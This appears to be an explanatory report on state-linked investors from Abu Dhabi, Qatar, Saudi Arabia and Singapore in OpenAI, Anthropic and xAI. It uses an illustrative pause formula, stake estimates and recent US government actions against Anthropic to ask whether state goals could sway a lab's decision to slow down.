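# Gulf sovereign wealth in frontier AI labs: does state money bring state goals into decisions to slow down?

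## How does a company's reason to race differ from a state's?

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The three American firms, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, compete with one another. They are the main examples of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

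Frontier labs sometimes have reason to hold back. Anthropic, for example, at first called its Mythos model too dangerous for a broad release (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Restraint here means a lab's choice to pause, delay or limit the training or release of a model it could go ahead with. Restraint costs money, and the owners bear part of the cost. A government that owns shares may also lose progress on strategic goals, because it may have bought the shares partly to get chips, influence or security. The question here is whether those goals affect a lab's decision to slow down.

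A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns and runs apart from its ordinary budget, such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala or the Qatar Investment Authority. "State-linked investor" is a broader term for any investor that a government owns, controls or chairs. MGX and HUMAIN fit only the broader term. Mubadala launched MGX in 2024 with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, and a serving security official chairs its board. HUMAIN, which has invested in xAI, is an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

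### Two kinds of race

Companies race each other for customers, capital and staff. A lab that stops while its rivals carry on can lose all of these and still have bills to pay. Semafor put Anthropic's spending on compute (the chips and data centres that train and run its models) at $1.25 billion a month or more in mid-2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing disclosed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Rent on such leases is generally due whether or not the lab is training models.

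Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, and each might still refuse to go first. But firms are subject to governments, which can ban a practice for all of them at once, inspect them, and fine those that cheat. A firm that obeys then has some assurance that its rivals are obeying too. An industry agreement can provide some of the same assurance if outsiders audit it, but competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product, so the labs might need the government's permission first.

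Governments race each other for security and power. A government that stops racing worries that another will gain a weapon, an intelligence tool or an economic lead it cannot match. No authority stands above governments to enforce a deal. If one breaks a promise to slow down, the others can do little more than protest, impose sanctions or break the promise themselves. Much of the harm comes from suspicion. A government that cannot see into its rival's data centres has reason to prepare for the worst, and those preparations look like cheating to the rival.

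Domestic rules, or an industry agreement that holds, can end a race between companies. Ending a race between states requires a treaty, with some way for each government to detect violations by the others before it falls too far behind to respond. That takes much longer, and a computation inside a building is harder to observe from abroad than a missile silo.

State money could bring a government's fears into a firm that would otherwise worry about its customers. But a binding American law would stop an American lab whatever its Gulf shareholders wanted, so an investor's strategic goals matter only where the lab still has a choice, though they might also affect whether such a law passes.

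### A rule for when a lab pauses

A small formula helps to keep the quantities apart. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A lab pauses when

$$B > L + \alpha S$$

Here B is the safety benefit of the pause as the lab judges it, and L is the lab's commercial loss. S is the strategic loss, or how much the pause sets back the strategic goals of the investor's government. The influence weight α measures how much the lab takes those goals into account in its decision, from 0 (not at all) upward. B, L and S are in the same units.

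Suppose the lab's benefit from pausing is B = 10, its own loss is L = 8, and the state's loss is S = 30. If the lab gives the state's loss a weight of α = 0.05, the state investor adds 1.5 to the lab's loss from pausing. The total is 9.5, which is less than 10, so the lab pauses. If α = 0.1, the investor adds 3, the total is 11, and the lab carries on. The tipping point is (B − L)/S = 2/30, or about 0.067. The pause can therefore fail without anyone giving the lab orders, if the lab gives the state's loss more than about a fifteenth of the weight it gives its own. The threshold is this low because the state's loss is large and the case for pausing was close.

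When S is positive, state influence changes the outcome only if B is greater than L but no greater than L + αS. If B is less than L, the lab would have kept going even if pension funds were its only shareholders, so Abu Dhabi's investment did not cause the decision. L includes the pressure to compete with other companies. A law that binds every lab shrinks L, because rivals can no longer take customers from a lab that slows down, but it doesn't directly change α and may not shrink S.

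S can also be negative, because a government might gain from a pause if, say, it wants time to catch up or fears an accident. A larger α would then make restraint easier. The next steps are to estimate S, then α, and then to ask whether S may be negative.

### Control without shares

All this assumes that ownership is a good guide to a state's influence. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) gives the main reason to doubt that. It finds that the Chinese state has less control over the firms it owns, and more control over private firms, than its shareholdings suggest.

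"Beyond Ownership: State Capitalism and the Chinese Firm" describes a government that collects few dividends from its own companies, often fails to get its decisions carried out, and influences those companies mainly as their regulator. The state also has influence over private firms. Of the hundred largest, ninety-five had a founder or controller who sat, or had once sat, in a party or state body such as a People's Congress. In 2010 the national planning agency called in the main cooking-oil producers three times to discourage price rises, and at one meeting told them to freeze prices for four months. The producers complied, although cooking oil was not under formal price control. In 2009 a state-owned steelmaker in Shandong province took 67% of a private competitor despite its owner's repeated objections.

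Milhaupt and Zheng write that in every economy the state keeps some control over firms it does not own, through taxes, regulation and subsidies. Their American example is General Motors. In March 2009 the Obama administration forced out the company's chief executive by threatening to withhold bailout money, before the government acquired its 60% stake in June. Milhaupt and Zheng do not call ownership irrelevant, and their strongest evidence is about a state that often works outside its own legal rules.

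A government that is also a customer can exploit the race between companies by taking its business to whichever lab objects least. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to put Anthropic's models to "any lawful use". Anthropic, which the US government did not own, insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the talks collapsed in late February. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording within hours, though it later renegotiated some of the terms.

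The government then went well beyond changing suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from any business with it, including non-military business. The order calls the record behind these measures "slim". Anthropic puts the damage at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

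The designation rested on two statutes, and the courts have split, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August the California court struck down one designation as unlawful and as retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In this reading, what Anthropic does is build limits into its own model. The company asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge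 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Earlier in the same case, the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the terms of the rule, the court compared one firm's L with a state's S and found the firm's loss smaller. Anthropic's two exceptions limited what a customer could do with a model, which is narrower than pausing one, but a lab considering a pause would still have reason to read the opinion closely.

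On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before it could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The department often uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China. No known earlier letter was this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

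Anthropic received the US government's directive to suspend access to its models at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood the government to be worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and it considered the technique minor. The reason in the letter, which Reuters saw, comes from competition between states. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

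The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026), and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the restrictions on both models had ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). By then Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, DW reported.

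Anthropic had no choice about withdrawing the models and objected to it, so the withdrawal was not restraint in the sense defined above. It still bears on both kinds of race. Washington showed that it could stop a lab within hours without owning a share. Anthropic complained that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier labs, which is also a fair description of how one government could end a company race, if the legal basis held up. But Washington applied the standard only to Anthropic. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that Anthropic said could find the same flaws, stayed on the market, so Anthropic alone bore the burden of stopping while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

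The parallel with China is limited. American officials had to act under statutes, and a judge threw out part of what they did. The Pentagon's pressure also did not get Anthropic to give up its two exceptions, so a government can penalize a lab heavily without changing its position.

Milhaupt and Zheng argue that large Chinese firms prosper by capturing the state, which in their usage includes aligning themselves with its leaders' goals in return for credit, subsidies and protection. Influence then runs from the firm to the government as well. A frontier lab might do something similar by persuading a government that the lab's lead is a matter of national security. If it succeeded, the government would see the lab's commercial loss from a pause as its own strategic loss, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the reason to race came from the company or the state.

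The argument also applies better to the US government than to the United Arab Emirates. Taxing and regulating a firm requires jurisdiction over it, and the UAE cannot send an American lab an export directive or ban it from American defence contracts. A foreign government can offer money now, the prospect of more later, and land and power for data centres. Shares may be a poor measure of the influence it gains this way, but they are the part that leaves a public record.

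## Which governments own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI?

Investors linked to the governments of Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman, Singapore and Abu Dhabi own shares in at least one of the three labs. Abu Dhabi is one of the seven emirates of the UAE and has its own funds. Where public figures allow an estimate, the stakes are a few per cent at most.

The labs raised most of this money in funding rounds, in which a private company sells new shares to chosen investors. The rounds are named by letter, such as Series C. The table also includes a bankruptcy sale, a sale of employees' shares, and Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market.

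| Lab | Investor | Government | Round, size and date | Investor's own amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | Abu Dhabi | First purchase, 2024 | – |
| OpenAI | MGX | Abu Dhabi | Round at a $300 billion valuation, 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | MGX | Abu Dhabi | Sale of employees' shares, by February 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | MGX | Abu Dhabi | $122 billion, March 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | ATIC Third International | Abu Dhabi | FTX bankruptcy sale, $884 million, March 2024 | $500 million |
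| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Series F, $13 billion, September 2025; Series G, $30 billion, February 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | GIC | Singapore | Series F, G and H, 2025 to 2026 | More than $4.5 billion in all |
| Anthropic | Temasek | Singapore | Series G and H, 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | MGX | Abu Dhabi | Series G, $30 billion, February 2026 | "Hundreds of millions" in talks |
| Anthropic | MGX | Abu Dhabi | Series H, $65 billion, May 2026 | – |
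| Anthropic | MGX | Abu Dhabi | IPO, $81.3 billion, November 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Abu Dhabi Investment Council | Abu Dhabi | A backer by November 2026 | – |
| xAI | Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding | Qatar, Oman, and a Saudi prince | Series C, December 2024 | – |
| xAI | MGX | Abu Dhabi | Series E, $20 billion, early 2026 | – |
| xAI | HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | Series E, $20 billion, early 2026 | $3 billion, now SpaceX shares |

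Most of the last column is empty because the investors rarely say what they paid. The UAE's state news agency reports on each MGX board meeting, but it gives the size of a round or the value of the company, not the amount MGX invested. Qatar's fund and Temasek have not published how much they invested in Anthropic either.

### How Gulf money reached Anthropic

In March 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic to repay its customers. It had bought the stake, about 8% of the company, for $500 million in 2021. Anthropic refused to let Saudi investors buy, and its executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report based on unnamed sources and quoted by The Block. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* notes that the company's founders could reject buyers.

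The largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which paid $500 million for 16,664,167 shares. Data Center Dynamics describes it as a sovereign wealth fund owned by the Abu Dhabi government, while Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* calls it an associate of Mubadala. The next largest buyer, the trading firm Jane Street, spent almost $100 million.

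ATIC bought about 57% of that sale by value. Two months later FTX sold its remaining 15 million shares for $452 million, and the top buyer was a venture capital firm, G Squared, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. Across both sales, ATIC bought $500 million of the $1.336 billion in shares sold, or 37%. If FTX's whole holding was still 8% of Anthropic, ATIC acquired about 3% of the company.

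It isn't clear how broad Anthropic's refusal was. Semafor wrote in 2026 that the company had at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds. The reports from 2024 mention only Saudi Arabia, and the founders' acceptance of ATIC fits that narrower refusal better. A broader refusal could also be consistent with accepting ATIC, because ATIC's payment went to FTX's creditors. Anthropic itself therefore took no Gulf money in 2024, even though a Gulf government had become one of its owners.

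Anthropic changed course the next year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended taking Gulf money in a memo to staff, and in September 2025 the Qatar Investment Authority joined the $13 billion Series F at a valuation of $183 billion, as Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) reported. Anthropic named the fund as a "significant" investor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital the startup "had previously ignored". That is true of money paid to the company, but it leaves out ATIC, whose money did not go to Anthropic. The Qatari fund also took part in the next round, according to The Daily Star's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, now valued at $380 billion*.

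MGX had a more prominent role in that round, the $30 billion Series G of 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed it among five co-leads, behind the two leaders, GIC and the American investment firm Coatue. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". If the final amount was in that range, MGX supplied at most about 3% of the round, despite being a co-lead.

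In May, MGX joined Anthropic's $65 billion Series H, which valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic named GIC as a co-lead and MGX and Temasek as significant investors, but did not list the Qatari fund. MGX then bought more shares in the November IPO, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, another of the emirate's state funds, also backs Anthropic.

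Singapore has had a larger role in these rounds than any Gulf government. GIC, which manages the country's reserves, invested a significant sum in Anthropic's Series F and then led its Series G, according to GIC (2026). *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion and owns about 1% of Anthropic. Temasek, another investment company owned by the Singaporean state, bought into Series G and Series H, according to Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. Any effect that state ownership has on a lab could therefore come from Singapore as well as from the Gulf.

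No state fund bought shares in the $26 billion private sale that Anthropic held alongside its IPO. The buyers were seven chip and cloud companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

### How much of Anthropic does MGX own?

The IPO gave the first public evidence. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at that price. The stake itself must be worth more than that, because the gain excludes what MGX paid for the shares.

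Dividing the gain by the value of the company therefore gives a floor on MGX's share. That day's price put Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion if one counts every share that may yet come into existence, for instance through staff options, and at about $1.27 trillion on the shares that exist now, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The two floors, in billions of dollars, are

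$$\frac{20}{1{,}750} \approx 1.1\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20}{1{,}270} \approx 1.6\%$$

MGX's true share depends on what it paid, which it has not published. If it had paid a hypothetical $5 billion in total, its stake would be worth $25 billion, or between 1.4% and 2.0% of the company.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, lists only Amazon and Alphabet as large shareholders and does not name financial investors with less than 5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. So MGX probably owns between 1% and 5%, likely near the bottom of that range. Amazon has about 14.7%, Alphabet about 13.7%, and Amodei and his six co-founders together about 10%.

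The $20 billion gain is hard to explain from the 2026 rounds alone. If MGX put a full $1 billion into Series G, it has gained at most $3.6 billion, since Anthropic's valuation has risen 4.6-fold, from $380 billion to $1.75 trillion. The actual gain would be smaller because Anthropic has issued new shares since. The remaining $16.4 billion would have to come mainly from Series H, where each dollar has gained at most 81 cents. MGX would have needed to invest about $20 billion in that round, close to a third of the total, while Altimeter, one of the lead investors, put in $2 billion. The IPO shares rose only 17% on the first day, too little to account for the difference.

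Most of the gain therefore probably comes from shares that MGX bought earlier and more cheaply. Varghese confirms that MGX already held a stake before Series G. Those shares may include the Anthropic shares that ATIC bought from FTX in 2024, since ATIC has links to Mubadala, a founding partner of MGX. This is only a guess, and an undisclosed purchase in 2025 would also fit. If ATIC still holds its shares separately, the government of Abu Dhabi owns more of Anthropic than MGX's figure implies.

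A stake of this size is a small fraction of the company but a large sum of money. If a pause at Anthropic cut its share price by 10%, MGX would lose more than $2 billion on paper. Fidelity and every other shareholder would lose the same percentage, so the rule for pausing counts this as part of the commercial loss, L, not the strategic loss, S.

### OpenAI and xAI

MGX has invested in OpenAI more often than in Anthropic or xAI. It first bought OpenAI shares in 2024, the year it was founded. In September 2025 its board reviewed an "additional major investment" in the round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's board meeting* (2025) from WAM, the state news agency. By February 2026 MGX had also bought shares from OpenAI employees, which WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026) counts as its fourth follow-on investment.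 In March it co-led the $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on, bringing its total to at least six purchases in about two years.

MGX's stake in OpenAI can't be estimated by the method used for Anthropic, because OpenAI has no public share price and MGX has announced no gain on it. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) gives OpenAI's latest private valuation, as of June, as $852 billion. At that price, each $1 billion buys about 0.12% of the company, and a 1% stake costs $8.5 billion. The same money bought a stake almost three times as large at the $300 billion valuation, before later share issues diluted it. MGX could own more than 1% if it invested heavily in the early rounds, but public information doesn't establish whether it does.

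xAI's Gulf investors came from more countries. Hancock reports that the Qatar Investment Authority, the Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding all took part in its Series C in December 2024. Kingdom Holding is a doubtful entry in the table because it is the company of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a member of the Saudi royal family, whose business interests are not the same as the government's goals.

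HUMAIN is a clearer case because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs it. HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI's $20 billion Series E and described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder. MGX, which already owned some xAI shares, also joined the round. Soon afterwards, xAI merged with SpaceX, and HUMAIN's xAI shares became SpaceX shares.

The merger turned Saudi Arabia's visible stake in an AI lab, held through HUMAIN, into a very small stake in a company that also launches rockets. SpaceX was heading for a listing at $1.77 trillion when Hancock wrote in June. If HUMAIN's shares were still worth only the $3 billion it paid for them, they would make up about 0.17% of the combined company. They may well have risen in value, so this figure is also a minimum.

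Two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, invested in SpaceX in 2022. If they kept their shares, the same merger gave them a small stake in xAI that they had not set out to buy.

### Whose money does MGX invest?

MGX invests outside investors' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. On 1 July 2026 it announced that its first fund with outside investors, MGX Fund I, had raised $49 billion from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026). The fund's target was $45 billion, and it has invested in 14 companies.

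Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026) reports that the outside investors include regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and other large institutions. Taking outside money makes MGX more like a private asset manager than a traditional Gulf fund, which mostly invests government money, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. MGX's managers describe it as a private investment firm, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it state-owned. Both descriptions are partly accurate, because Abu Dhabi's national champions founded the firm and a senior member of the ruling family chairs it, but a pension fund on another continent may own part of the shares it manages.

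The floor of 1.1% to 1.6% applies to the shares MGX manages, and Abu Dhabi's own financial interest could be lower. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of MGX's Anthropic shares are in Fund I and that outsiders supplied 80% of the fund's money. Abu Dhabi would then own 60% of MGX's stake, and a 1.1% floor would fall to about 0.7%. MGX has not said how it divides its holdings in the labs between Fund I and its founders' own money, or how much of the fund's money is foreign.

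Outside money could affect how MGX responds to a proposed pause. A pension fund that invests with MGX has no strategic goals in Abu Dhabi and is owed a return, so MGX would have trouble justifying a decision that served the emirate's policy but lost money. Its board seems to take this duty seriously. In October it discussed selling some holdings to return cash to investors early, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026). A government that wanted its shares mainly for influence would be less eager to sell.

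However, the manager of such a fund normally decides what to buy, when to sell and how to vote. If that is true of Fund I, outside money increases the number of shares held under Sheikh Tahnoon's chairmanship without giving the outside investors a say in how those shares are used. Some of these investors are Gulf sovereign funds, not private investors. NDTV reports that MGX plans to spend around $10 billion a year for the next few years. The fund lets it make larger investments than it could with its founders' capital alone.

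### A possible American stake

The US government may also have had a chance to become a shareholder in OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had floated a plan to give it 5%, according to an early July 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. At the $852 billion valuation, that stake would be worth about $43 billion, several times MGX's minimum share of Anthropic. It would also belong to a government that already has legal power over the lab. It is unclear whether the administration took up the idea or whether Altman still favours it.

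## What do Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha want from AI?

If a Gulf fund wanted only a return, it would lose from a pause what any other shareholder loses, and its strategic loss, S, would be zero. Abu Dhabi wants more than a return. It is bringing AI into its own administration, it wants hundreds of thousands of American chips, and it has spent years courting the US government, which licenses their export. Saudi Arabia and Qatar want chips too, but it is harder to tell why they hold shares in the labs.

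### Abu Dhabi's plans

The UAE appointed the world's first minister for artificial intelligence in 2017, according to Gulf News. Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 aims for an "AI-native government", one that uses AI throughout its services and internal work. Fitzgerald puts the cost at $3.5 billion, less than a fifth of MGX's paper gain on Anthropic. Issuing permits and answering residents' questions takes a reliable model, but probably not the best one, so Abu Dhabi could still meet this goal if the next release were long delayed.

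Selling computing power is a larger ambition. G42 offers what it calls "sovereign AI". EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) explains that a ministry or bank in the Middle East or Africa runs its AI on G42's machines but keeps the legal and political control it would have if it owned them. That business needs many advanced chips, which come mainly from Nvidia, an American firm.

MGX handles the investment side. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and it is working towards more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). WAM named six people at MGX's October board meeting. Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman, is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala, the state fund that co-founded MGX, and Jassem Al Zaabi has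 headed the emirate's finance department. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman are the chief executive and the general counsel of G42, the other founder. The sixth was MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi. At least three of the six would already know the government's view of a pause.

Tahnoon's security work suggests another reason to want good models. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* cites press reports and academic research linking him to the surveillance and hacking of Emirati dissidents. One example is ToTok, a messaging app that a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab traced to Tahnoon through G42. G42 declined to comment. The article gives no evidence that anyone in Abu Dhabi has used an American lab's model for such work, and S would be larger if they had.

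### Chips for investment

Before 2025 the US government banned major exports of AI chips to the Gulf because officials feared the chips would reach China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). They were particularly worried about G42. Senate Banking Democrats point out in *American National Security for Sale* that G42 built its infrastructure with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and cite press reports that G42 supplied technology China used to improve its missiles. Tahnoon lobbied the Biden administration for chips during its last two years, with little success.

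On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have capped the UAE's purchases of advanced chips. A day later it announced a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42, and build a data-centre campus drawing five gigawatts of power. The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The White House said the UAE would also build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own.

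Delivery was slow at first. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 chips, 7% of the yearly total in the agreement and about a third of G42's share. Combs reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) that the first Nvidia shipments were announced in May 2026.

Then, on 10 July 2026, the department removed most of the remaining obstacles. The rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) exempts the UAE government, G42, G42's cloud division Core42 and eight American companies operating in the country from needing licences for advanced chips. The eight companies, listed in Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), include OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic, so Emirati ownership of a lab does not by itself exempt the lab.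 MGX still needs licences, but the department intends to "favorably review" its applications. The rule also moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries that otherwise contains only members of the international export-control regimes. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

The department's reasons included the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States, which the department valued at over $1 trillion and said had benefited AI among other industries. The notice does not tie a specific number of chips to a specific amount of investment. It requires G42 and Core42 to apply again to keep their approved status if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027.

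Export-control lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could comply. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. It has held exploratory talks about such a sale. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* reports that Emirati officials have indicated that they plan to make G42 a US company with mostly American owners. The experts also disagree about Washington's motive. It may want a way out if chips leak to China, something to trade at each renewal, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in Intel.

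American ownership would damage the "sovereign AI" business, because US law lets investigators with a warrant obtain an American company's data wherever it is stored. If Emirati leaders accept that damage, they must value the chips more than owning a national champion outright.

The Gulf states' shares in the labs may help them keep getting chips. EnterpriseAM argues that AI is propping up the American stock market, which gives the Trump administration a reason to avoid a quarrel with a large investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This is the journalists' inference, and no official has confirmed it. If it is right, the shares serve a strategic goal even if MGX never tries to influence the labs.

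### World Liberty Financial

Sheikh Tahnoon also does business with President Trump's family. Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, an Abu Dhabi vehicle backed by Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the company. Eric Trump signed the agreement, and $187 million of the first $250 million was allocated to Trump family entities, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026).

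Trump's financial disclosure supports part of this. Hindustan Times reports that he declared $263 million from the sale of the stake. The Washington Post reports nearly the same total, but attributes $65 million to an equity sale and $196 million to a stablecoin transaction. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.

MGX has its own link to World Liberty, the Trump family's company, which announced in May 2025 that MGX would use the company's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Whoever issues a stablecoin earns interest on the dollars behind it. Bloomberg calculated that a 4% yield on Binance's holding would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family could claim about $30 million. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, who were both at MGX's October meeting, joined World Liberty's board after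 the 49% purchase, according to Senate Banking Democrats.

Critics allege that this money bought policy. The Democrats count at least ten decisions that favoured the UAE after the investment, including the chip approvals, but their report did not establish a quid pro quo. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that World Liberty's spokesman called the supposed link to chip policy "100% false" and that the White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives. In October a shareholder of Circle, a rival stablecoin issuer, sued, alleging that the deals broke the constitutional ban on presidents taking foreign payments without Congress's consent. No court has ruled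 that they did. When the US bank regulator gave preliminary approval to a World Liberty trust bank in August, it attached three indirect investors' promises not to seek board seats, one of them signed by Eric Trump, according to Ledger Insights.

The timing fits the allegation, but the treatment of the UAE's neighbours weakens it. Saudi Arabia received permission for the same number of chips, 35,000, in 2025, and Qatar for far more a year later, though neither is known to own part of World Liberty. The Gulf states might have got chips anyway because they had money and power plants to offer. Neither neighbour received the UAE's new export status, but the Iran war explains that at least as well as the crypto deal does.

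It is also unclear whose interest the purchase served. Tahnoon is both an official and a businessman, and a private bet on the Trump family would not count towards the UAE's S. If the aim was influence, that influence may not last, because Senator Elizabeth Warren, who calls the deal "corruption, plain and simple", is expected to take over the Senate Banking Committee in January 2027.

### Riyadh and Doha

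Saudi Arabia's interest in AI begins with Vision 2030, the plan it adopted in 2016 to make its economy less dependent on oil. The Public Investment Fund pays for much of the plan. In 2025 the fund set up HUMAIN, which builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops Arabic-language models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and HUMAIN.

HUMAIN therefore has more at stake in its own data centres than in its small SpaceX holding. A pause in training would hurt it if labs then rented fewer machines. But running existing models would still take computing power, and other customers could rent some of the idle capacity. A pause at xAI alone would not reduce the kingdom's chip allowance. Riyadh lacks the UAE's access to chips. It is outside the favoured group, and Washington approved only 35,000 chips for it in 2025.

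Qatar looks the most like an ordinary investor. It founded the Qatar Investment Authority in 2005 to invest its surplus oil and gas revenue and leave an income for later generations. That mandate would give the authority a reason to own shares in Anthropic and xAI even if Qatar had no AI strategy.

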